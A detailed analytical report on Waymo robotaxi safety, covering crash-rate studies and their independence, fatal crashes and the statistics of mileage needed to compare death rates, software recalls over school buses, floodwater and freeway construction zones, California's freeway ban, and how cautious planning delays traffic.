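Chase calls it "incongruous" to claim a safety benefit from crashes with no occupant when the service exists to carry people. Teoh and colleagues accept that putting fewer people at risk may benefit the public, but warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse that benefit. The benefit is real where a Waymo replaces a human taxi driver, who can get hurt while looking for a fare.

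### Other criticism

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also said that about 80% of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with a human average of about 30%. But in the IIHS study, front-to-rear crashes made up 30% of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes and 31% of human drivers' police-reportable crashes. The lobby group may have used newer data or included many minor bumps, but its figure is of little use for judging more serious crashes.

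Its research director, Shaun Kildare, called Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket" compared with the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023. That objection is valid for rare outcomes but not for injury crashes.

The transport writer David Zipper takes a similar view of the whole industry. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers "We Don't Know" and criticises enthusiasts of companies such as Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. That is still the right answer for companies that don't publish their driverless mileage, but it is harder to defend for Waymo's ordinary crashes since the IIHS study, which came out six months after the article.

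Streetsblog NYC (2026) objected that Waymo's cars have not replaced dangerous car trips, and asked the company whether they had brought any city closer to eliminating road deaths and serious injuries. Anthony Perez, a Waymo policy manager, replied that the company wants people to leave their own cars at home and use its safer service. City-wide statistics can't yet show whether Waymo has had this effect. In 2024, Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in the San Francisco area, where people drove about 10.5 billion miles outside freeways. Even if every Waymo mile had replaced a human one and prevented every crash on it, total crashes would have fallen by only about 0.1%.

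A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in *Nature Communications* matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 human crashes in similar conditions, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. The automated vehicles did better in most situations but may be weaker at dawn or dusk, when their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent, and when turning, when they were about twice as frequent. These results don't carry over directly to Waymo, because the data include cars with a human driver in charge. Still, they are a reason to publish crash rates by light conditions, which neither Waymo nor IIHS does.

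Police records offer a check that doesn't depend on the companies' accounts. Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) reports that the other driver fled in 43 of 88 Waymo crashes found in four years of Phoenix-area records. Experts suggested confusion and sudden braking as possible causes, while Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to hit-and-runs. If the 88 include nearly all the crashes that police recorded, Waymo's rate in Phoenix would be about one police-recorded crash per million miles, close to the 1.10 that IIHS estimated by reading the federal reports.

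### The retracted comparison with New York's drivers

In July 2026, Open Plans, a New York advocacy group, and a transport research programme at Hunter College reported that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's Uber, Lyft and other for-hire drivers. Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that the comparison was based on three such crashes for Waymo across the country and 16 for the New York fleet. Waymo objected to the definition of "serious" and to comparing different places.

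The researchers later retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data on serious crashes and in how its agencies define them. The claim was already weak because it rested on only three Waymo crashes, so a ratio of 1.5 is compatible with anything from about 0.3 to 4.4. According to Miller (2026) in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, one of the three occurred when a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars stopped at a red light in San Francisco and pushed one of them into an empty Waymo that was also waiting.

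In the original analysis, Waymo also had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the for-hire fleet. That figure is unreliable too, since it comes from the same retracted comparison. In *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans now calls Waymo's preliminary safety record encouraging but asks for more miles in more conditions. It also says New York should require robotaxi companies to compare their safety with that of professional drivers before licensing them. That request is sensible because the retraction leaves no reliable comparison of Waymo with the city's for-hire drivers.

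### How independent the evidence is

The table ranks the main crash and claims comparisons from most to least independent of Waymo.

| Study | Who did the analysis | Waymo data | Human comparison | Journal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | Federal crash reports, sorted again by IIHS | Police records for whole urban areas | Submitted |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | Swiss Re and Waymo | Liability claims over 25.3 million miles | Insurance claims | Submitted |
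| Kusano and colleagues | Waymo | Federal crash reports, sorted by Waymo | Police records, adjusted by Waymo | Published |

Waymo's researchers have published their crash study in a peer-reviewed journal, while the independent IIHS study is still awaiting publication. However, IIHS repeated the sorting of hundreds of crash reports, which peer reviewers don't usually do, though they can check whether a method is sound.

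Teoh and Kidd of IIHS wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo's researchers and Di Lillo of Swiss Re, so the three groups share some ideas about how to make a fair comparison. But IIHS paid for its own study, chose a different benchmark and published less favorable results than Waymo did, including the 35% for San Francisco.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* is also independent, but it doesn't estimate crash rates. Every estimate of Waymo's crash or claims rate uses the mileage that Waymo publishes. An error in that mileage would affect all of the estimates, so their agreement doesn't rule one out. But the error would have to be very large to bring Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study up to that of human drivers. Its cars would have to have driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million Waymo reported.

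## Deaths, and how many miles it takes to compare them

At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. Average human drivers would have been in about seven or eight fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The difference favours Waymo, but two deaths are too few to show how large its advantage is.

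Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths. It says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, but intends to add the comparison later. For now, it counts deaths in its other categories, including serious-injury-or-worse crashes. Combining deaths with serious injuries makes sense, because counting serious injuries alone would make a technology look safer if it turned serious injuries into deaths. But human drivers cause far more serious injuries than deaths, so the combined rate could fall steeply even if deaths fell much less.

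### The fatal crashes so far

Waymo's federal filings on the two crashes, NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724* (2025) and *Report 30270-11713*, match police and press accounts on the main facts.

| | San Francisco | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 19 January 2025, 6:07 pm | 14 September 2025, 1:21 am |
| Place | 6th and Harrison Streets | Near Rural Road and Lemon Street |
| What the Waymo was doing | Standing in a queue at a traffic light | Slowing to turn right into a parking lot, at 8 mph |
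| What the others did | A speeding vehicle hit the queue and drove another vehicle into the back of the Waymo | A motorcycle hit the Waymo's rear left corner, and a car then hit the fallen rider |
| Who died | A passenger in another vehicle | The motorcyclist, aged 18 |
| People in the Waymo | None | None |
| In Waymo's comparison? | Yes | Almost certainly |

In the San Francisco crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars. OODA Loop's *While Waymo not blamed in multi-car wreck, it's the first fatal collision* reports that six vehicles were struck and that the crash also killed a dog. It was the first fatal crash in US federal records to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Highways News' *San Francisco*, Waymo said its car was stopped in traffic when a vehicle "traveling at an extreme rate of speed" hit another vehicle, which then hit the Waymo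 from behind.

The Tempe crash is harder to assess because the Waymo was moving. According to NHTSA's copy of the filing, the Waymo had its right turn signal on and was yielding to a pedestrian crossing the driveway on the pavement. The motorcycle approached in the same lane and hit the Waymo from behind. The rider fell into the road to the Waymo's left, where a passing car hit him and drove on. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) identifies the second car as a Chevrolet Camaro. Its driver turned herself in several hours later and faced a pending felony charge for leaving the scene.

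A driver should yield to a pedestrian in that position. But the filing doesn't give the motorcycle's speed or how sharply the Waymo slowed, so outsiders can't tell whether a gentler approach would have prevented the first impact. The company also supplied the account of the Waymo's movements.

Federal data suggest that the list is nearly complete up to July 2026. *Has Waymo Caused a Fatal Crash*, an article by the law firm Reyes Law, counts 1,434 automated-driving crashes across all companies from June 2025 through July 2026, after removing duplicates. Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of them, and the Tempe crash was the only one with a reported death. The firm's wording suggests that a crash in Dallas in August 2026 may also have been fatal. That crash would not affect the comparison, which runs through June and includes no Dallas miles.

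That tally doesn't cover February to May 2025, but Waymo's results limit what could be missing. Its published percentages imply two serious-injury-or-worse crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, whose metropolitan area includes Tempe. The January 2025 crash is one of the two in San Francisco, and the Phoenix crash is almost certainly the one in Tempe. At most one more fatal crash could be in Waymo's count, although others could be missing from it because their police reports are pending.

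Two of Waymo's three serious-injury-or-worse crashes were therefore probably fatal. For human drivers in the same cities, about one in seven such crashes is fatal. If Waymo's true share were the same, at least two out of three crashes would be fatal only about 6% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to read Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury-or-worse crashes as 95% fewer deaths.

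### Where the figure of 275 million miles comes from

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. They began with the easiest case, in which nobody dies.

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If driverless cars had a death rate of *F* per mile, the chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be:

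(1 − *F*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*Fn*)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, the cars must cover so many miles that a fleet with a death rate of *F* would have only a 5% chance of avoiding a death:

e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05, which gives *Fn* ≈ 3

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries gives only 3.9 million miles. That is why Waymo could show a reduction in injury crashes years before it could say much about deaths.

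In 2016, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet covered 50.7 million miles from April to June 2026, and at that pace it would cover 275 million in about 16 months. However, Waymo drove those miles while carrying paying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before releasing them.

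At that pace Waymo passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but it has not passed the test, because the 275 million miles must contain no deaths. The required distance grows with each death:

| Deaths | Deaths expected at the human rate, for 95% confidence | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |

With two deaths, Waymo had covered less than half the necessary distance by June.

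The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, because it includes freeways and counts deaths instead of crashed vehicles. The San Francisco crash added one death to the national total, but a count of crashed vehicles would include every vehicle in it.

The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but was 1.33 in 2022, calculated from the national totals in Scanlon and colleagues. At the 2022 rate, the distance needed with no deaths would be 225 million miles instead of 275 million.

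### How many fatal crashes human drivers would have had

Scanlon and colleagues' county benchmarks for 2022 include one for fatal crashes, which fits Waymo better. Multiplying each county's rate by Waymo's mileage there gives the number of fatal crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. The paper has no rates for Austin or Atlanta, so the table uses the national rate for them.

| Area | Waymo's miles, millions | Human drivers' vehicles in fatal crashes, per billion miles | Expected over Waymo's miles |
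|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 24.2 | 2.2 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 39.5 | 3.3 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 23.5 | 1.6 |
| Austin and Atlanta | 29.7 | 18.0 | 0.5 |
| All areas | 271.3 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Two crashes instead of 7.6 is a reduction of 74%. By the Poisson method, the true reduction could be anywhere from 5% to 97%. That range only just excludes zero, so on these figures chance alone doesn't easily explain Waymo's lower number of crashes.

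But a third fatal crash would make this result statistically insignificant, and so would a modest error in the benchmark. San Francisco contributes more to the expected total than any other area, yet its benchmark rate comes from just 34 vehicles in one year. That rate also covers only San Francisco County, while Waymo's San Francisco mileage now includes quieter parts of the Bay Area. If human drivers on those miles had fatal crashes at the Los Angeles rate, the expected total would fall to 6.3, and the range would run from 96% fewer fatal crashes to 15% more.

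The benchmark also lacks the location weighting that Waymo applies to its other outcomes. Weighting could raise or lower it, because Waymo's busy central districts have more crashes but fewer fast roads. Waymo is therefore right to be cautious about publishing a death rate, even though it could publish a favourable one. The company says it waits until a calculation made beforehand shows that it has enough miles, which also keeps it from choosing to publish when the count happens to look good.

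The human figure includes crashes regardless of fault, so it would be wrong to compare the 7.6 with zero on the grounds that neither Waymo hit anyone.

### How many miles would reveal a halving

If Waymo's cars had half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, they would have had 3.8 on average over the distance driven so far, with about a 27% chance of two or fewer. The present count therefore fits a halving reasonably well, but it also fits a much larger reduction.

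Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of showing a real difference from human drivers, using a 95% confidence level. This formula reproduces their results, where *H* is the human rate per mile and *r* is the fleet's rate as a share of it:

miles needed = (1.96 + 0.84√*r*)² ÷ ((1 − *r*)² × *H*)

For a halving, *r* is 0.5 and the formula gives about 26 ÷ *H*, so Waymo must drive far enough for human drivers to have had about 26 fatal crashes. So far it has driven far enough for 7.6. The middle column below shows the published distances, which use the national rate of 18.0 per billion miles. The last column adapts them to a rate of 28.0, which matches Waymo's mix of cities.

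| Waymo's true reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed, national rate | Miles needed, Waymo's mix of cities |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 237 million | about 150 million |
| 90% | 340 million | about 220 million |
| 75% | 560 million | about 360 million |
| 50% | 1.45 billion | about 930 million |
| 25% | 6.43 billion | about 4.1 billion |

Waymo has driven enough miles to detect a reduction in the death rate of about 83% or more fairly reliably, but not a smaller one. At its April to June 2026 pace, it would reach 930 million miles in the second half of 2029. It will get there sooner if the fleet grows as planned, though expanding into places with lower death rates would increase the number of miles needed.

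Serious-injury-or-worse crashes are about six times as common nationally as fatal ones, so detecting a 90% reduction in them takes only 56 million miles. Waymo's 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles, so the company could report on that outcome long before it could report on deaths.

It is practically impossible to prove from death rates that a company's cars are slightly safer than human drivers, or slightly more dangerous. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating a death rate 20% below the human one would take 5 billion miles, and a fleet that really was 20% safer would still have only a 50% chance of demonstrating it. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 11 billion miles. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or about a thousand years at Waymo's recent pace.

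More miles also can't settle every doubt about deaths. These formulas treat crashes as independent events, which is reasonable for human drivers because one driver's mistake doesn't cause others to make it. But Waymo's cars share software, so a faulty update or a cyberattack, a risk Kalra and Paddock mention, could cause many fatal crashes in one day, even after hundreds of millions of uneventful miles. The past record gives little information about how likely this is.

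### Replaying fatal crashes in simulation

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need evidence besides driving, including simulation. Waymo's researchers also had too few miles to rely on driving alone. In 2019, the company's cars drove 6.1 million miles on public roads without a collision that carried a 10% or greater risk of seriously injuring anyone. But Scanlon (2021) acknowledged that human drivers would probably have had few such collisions over that distance too. At the Phoenix area's rate, they would have had about 0.15 fatal crashes.

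The researchers therefore reconstructed fatal crashes between human road users in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of a driver. According to Waymo, the software avoided 100% of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who was responding to someone else's action.

The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing a drunk driver who runs a red light at 70 mph with almost any software that obeys the signal and the speed limit would prevent the crash. The result does confirm that Waymo's software would not repeat those drivers' mistakes, which matters because such mistakes cause many deaths. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes in the data that Kalra and Paddock cite. The 82% is stronger evidence, because the other driver's mistake remains in the simulation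 and the software has to respond to it.

However, a study that starts from crashes in which human drivers failed can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause. If software prevented all 20 fatal human crashes in such a study but caused 20 other fatal crashes in situations that people handle easily, it would score 100% without reducing the number of fatal crashes. Finding those new crashes requires real driving or simulations of ordinary traffic in which nobody died.

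The result also depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces what the sensors would have detected and how other people would have moved. A driver might brake or swerve differently in front of a Waymo than in front of the original car. Results from Chandler's wide suburban streets are also of limited use for predicting results in San Francisco.

The crashes on real roads provide a weak check on the simulation. If half the human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes initiated the crash, the Chandler results would imply an overall reduction of about 91%, or 0.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's miles instead of 7.6. The chance of seeing two or more would be about 15%, so the actual count of two doesn't contradict the simulation. In both crashes another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and a car in that position may have no room to escape even if it notices the danger.

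## Recalls and safety investigations

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls of its driving software. The first three concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through freeway construction zones. Waymo reported no injuries from any of those faults, so the crash rates barely reflect them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still judged the freeway driving dangerous enough to ban.

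### Why a crash rate can miss dangerous driving

A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody keeps a clean crash record. In the same way, a Waymo that passes a school bus while children are getting off adds nothing to its injury rate unless it hits one of them. What such manoeuvres add to the rate is:

expected crashes = number of dangerous manoeuvres × chance that each one hits somebody

Suppose the fleet illegally passes 100 school buses a year, and each pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. That would injure one child every ten years on average. The fleet has recently had more than 100 any-injury crashes a year, so the passes would raise its injury rate by about 0.1%. That increase would be too small to detect in the data, but few parents would accept the risk.

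The crash rate shows that Waymo's cars have not often done things likely to hurt people, because there would have been more injuries if they had. But it is weak evidence about rare manoeuvres that could kill, and about freeway driving, which the comparison with human drivers leaves out.

### What a software recall involves

Owners usually take recalled cars to a dealer for repair. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so its recalls are mainly legal notices, and the cars can stay in service. In each notice, Waymo tells NHTSA what the safety defect is, how many vehicles have it and what the company is doing about it.

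Waymo usually makes recall decisions itself, through its Safety Board. Its Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive or send out an urgent software update. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall if a company refuses to file one. It can also open a recall query to examine whether a company's fix worked. After a recall, the company must send eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

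| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | Driving through freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, completed 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development, with the cars off freeways |
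| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, reportedly already installed |

The number of vehicles in a recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet, so a larger recall isn't necessarily more serious. The filing date also doesn't reliably show when a problem was fixed. Waymo finished the school-bus update more than three weeks before filing that recall, but it filed the flooding recall before it had a permanent fix.

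### Passing stopped school buses

When a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers must stop because children may be about to cross. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it. NHTSA found that the car passed close to students who were getting off, then continued along the other side of the bus past the stop arm.

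The cars had detected the school buses. Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

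A feature meant to stop Waymo's cars from obstructing traffic led them to break a law that protects children, which complicates the complaint that the cars are too cautious.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. The company linked the fault to no collisions and to 12 police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. It began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November.

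Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, reported more cases to Waymo. It listed 19 illegal passes, five of them after the company had promised an update and one with a student still in the road, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. The district's police chief said Waymo refused to stop operating, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*.

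The update did not end the illegal passes. On 1 December, a Waymo passed an Austin bus that was loading students and had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. By mid-January 2026, the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The total had risen by five since the letter, over a period that included the winter holidays.

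The later cases may have had different causes. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reported a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that a remote-assistance error allowed one of the illegal passes in Austin. Correcting the software's predictions would not prevent a mistake by a human agent. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order a recall. It began investigating the Austin cases in January and had not determined their probable cause by September.

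On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The weekly number of incidents could have fallen after the update even if most incidents came after it, because that period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while there were roughly 36 school weeks between the update and the query. If 40 of 100 incidents had happened in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly number would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7, or by more than 60%. The fleet also grew, so the fall per mile would have been larger.

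*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the total number of school bus incidents is hidden in NHTSA's published document. It also reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. That would be an improvement, although police don't cite every illegal pass and schools were closed for part of that time. The update probably made the passes less frequent, but it didn't stop them.

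### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, near Los Angeles. It happened during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to NHTSA, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Unlike the school-bus cases, this crash counts in Waymo's injury rate, and it is almost certainly one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in the results through June.

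Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

The claim is plausible because, if the car and a human driver both brake at about 0.7 g, the car has to start braking only about 0.3 seconds earlier to produce that difference. Software that monitors the road continuously can easily react that much sooner than a person.

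But the model gives the human driver the same starting speed as the Waymo. A careful person might have driven more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school. The same assumptions about braking show how much that could matter. Take a driver who needs one second to react:

| Speed before braking | Distance covered while reacting | Distance covered while braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 25 feet | 4 feet | Hits the child at 14 mph |
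| 12 mph | 18 feet | 7 feet | Stops about 5 feet before the child |

A person with ordinary reactions driving at 12 mph would have avoided the collision. This calculation is rough, and the true distances are not public, but it shows that Waymo's comparison assesses only whether the car reacted well once the child appeared. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

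NHTSA opened that investigation as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of its defect process, and the NTSB began a separate one. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion. Waymo has not filed a recall over the crash. It is hard to say whether there is a defect until investigators decide what speed was reasonable.

### Driving into floodwater

The flooding recall followed a single incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo acknowledges that a car can lose control in such water.

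In this case the sensors worked, but the vehicle slowed down when it should have stopped. Slowing down is a sensible reaction to a puddle, but not to water of unknown depth. The defect was limited to faster roads.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day, changing their maps and adding weather controls to keep them away from fast roads when the risk of flooding was higher. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The restrictions reduce the risk immediately, but they rely on Waymo predicting where water will collect. A car that encounters an unexpected flood could still make the same mistake.

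According to the filing, the permanent remedy is still in development. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report once it could describe the remedy. One incident is too little evidence to show whether the restrictions work, because the cars might not have encountered another flood for months even without them.

### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Fox News. Its cars started driving into construction zones five months later.

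The first 13 entries happened on three days. One Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation handled planned closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, it said, they either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car could therefore swerve away from a hazard into a closed lane and continue at speed.

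*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger's May post saying that the Waymo "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". This is one person's account, but its main point matches what Waymo told the regulator. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* noted that nobody reported any injuries or deaths from the April and May entries.

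The lack of collisions in 13 entries rules out only very high risks. If each entry had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, 13 entries would still pass without one about 5% of the time. Road workers also have little protection from a car travelling at freeway speed.

Waymo stopped freeway driving on 19 May, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. From 16 to 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones and made remote agents better able to help cars that enter them.

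The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, before every vehicle had the update. Public freeway service followed about a month later in all three areas, according to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). By November, Waymo was using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

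The fix lasted at most about four months. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead.

### California's freeway ban

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November 2026 and became public on 17 November, when KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) and other news reports covered it. It restricts both of Waymo's driverless permits, for commercial service and for testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore can't use empty cars to test a new fix on California freeways. The order doesn't affect surface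 streets.

Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes his reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working. Groveman also told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incursions. The repetition seems to have mattered to the department as much as the incidents did. The freeway ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

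Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. This is a weak answer because the DMV had objected to the risk to workers and had not claimed that anyone was hurt. However, Waymo also paused freeway driving in every other state while it reviewed its performance.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the first followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Most or all of these are probably new, since the June recall already covered 13 earlier entries. If so, the problem extended beyond the three cars near Burlingame.

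The second recall covers cars that stopped for police hand signals but did not stay stopped (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). According to The Machine Record, Waymo called both recalls standard steps in its approach to safety and, by one report, had already installed an update for the hand-signal fault. At the end of November, the company still had no final fix for the closed-lane fault, and its cars remained off freeways nationwide.

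### Isolated faults or a shared weakness?

Waymo's supporters can point out that the company corrects a mistake in every car at once. In 12 days, it updated how more than 3,000 vehicles respond to school buses, and it restricted the whole fleet on the day of the flood. No one can do the same for human drivers, who still pass school buses and drive into floods every year. On this view, each recall removes a fault from a system that already injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

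Because Waymo's cars share the same software, they also share its faults. In every recall filing from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) to the freeway recall of June 2026, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect. When five cars pass the same kind of closure sign in one day, as in the freeway incidents, they are all making the same mistake. Human drivers also follow one another into badly marked closures, but they don't all read the signs the same way.

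An update can also create a fault. Before August 2025, the feature that makes Waymo's cars clear the way for buses did not have this problem. The problem appeared when the company changed another part of the software, and testing before release did not catch it.

How much harm a shared fault can do depends on how quickly Waymo finds and corrects it:

expected harm = dangerous manoeuvres per week × weeks until the fix × chance of harm each time

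The school-bus fault lasted eight weeks from the first known case to the completed update. If the fleet grows from about 4,500 cars to the planned 20,000, a similar fault would produce about 4.5 times as many dangerous manoeuvres each week. To keep the expected harm the same, Waymo would have to find and correct such a fault in under two weeks. Growth therefore makes testing before release more important, even if the software doesn't get worse.

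A recall can establish that a behaviour is dangerous, but these recalls and investigations do not show that Waymo's cars illegally pass school buses or enter closed lanes more often than human drivers do. Waymo does not publish how often its cars do either per mile. Its Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the December recall, but the filing gives no figures.

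The best test of the two readings is whether Waymo's corrections last, and on freeways they haven't. Its cars entered construction zones again after changes in April and after a software update in June, though the company had judged them ready to return each time. This is good evidence that Waymo expanded its freeway service faster than it could test for unusual road layouts. The evidence is weaker for school buses, where illegal passes may have become much rarer and at least one had a human cause. NHTSA's query could settle the question if the agency publishes the number of incidents before and after the update and the miles driven in each period.

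## How cautious driving delays other traffic

A Waymo that lets a safe gap go by at a junction holds up the drivers behind it, even though its software is working as designed. In 2025 a Waymo manager acknowledged that overly passive cars become disruptive, and said the company had been making its cars more assertive. There is no public record of how much time other road users lose behind Waymos, so the evidence consists of complaints, partial logs and estimates.

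### Why an uncertain planner waits

The planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed. It relies on predictions of what everyone nearby might do next. If another car is slowing near a junction, for example, the software might predict a 90% chance that it will stop and a 10% chance that it will carry on. The planner has to choose a manoeuvre that is acceptable in both cases, and it repeats the calculation many times as the scene changes.

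A much simplified version of the choice between going and waiting is:

go only if *p* × *C* < *W*

Here *p* is the chance that going now leads to a collision, *C* is the penalty the developers assign to a collision, and *W* is the penalty for waiting. Suppose a collision counts the same as a million seconds of delay, and waiting adds five seconds. The car will then go only if *p* is below 1 in 200,000. If there is a 1% chance that the other driver won't give way, and a 1% chance of a collision in that case, *p* is 1 in 10,000. This is 20 times that limit, so the car waits.

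A low tolerance for collisions rules out many manoeuvres that would have ended well. If a car waits whenever the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000, going would have been fine 9,999 times out of 10,000. A human driver who sees the other driver wave might become almost certain that it is safe to go, but software that is less sure what the wave means has to wait until the other car's movement makes it clear. Waymo's actual settings are not public, and its planner is certainly more complicated than this.

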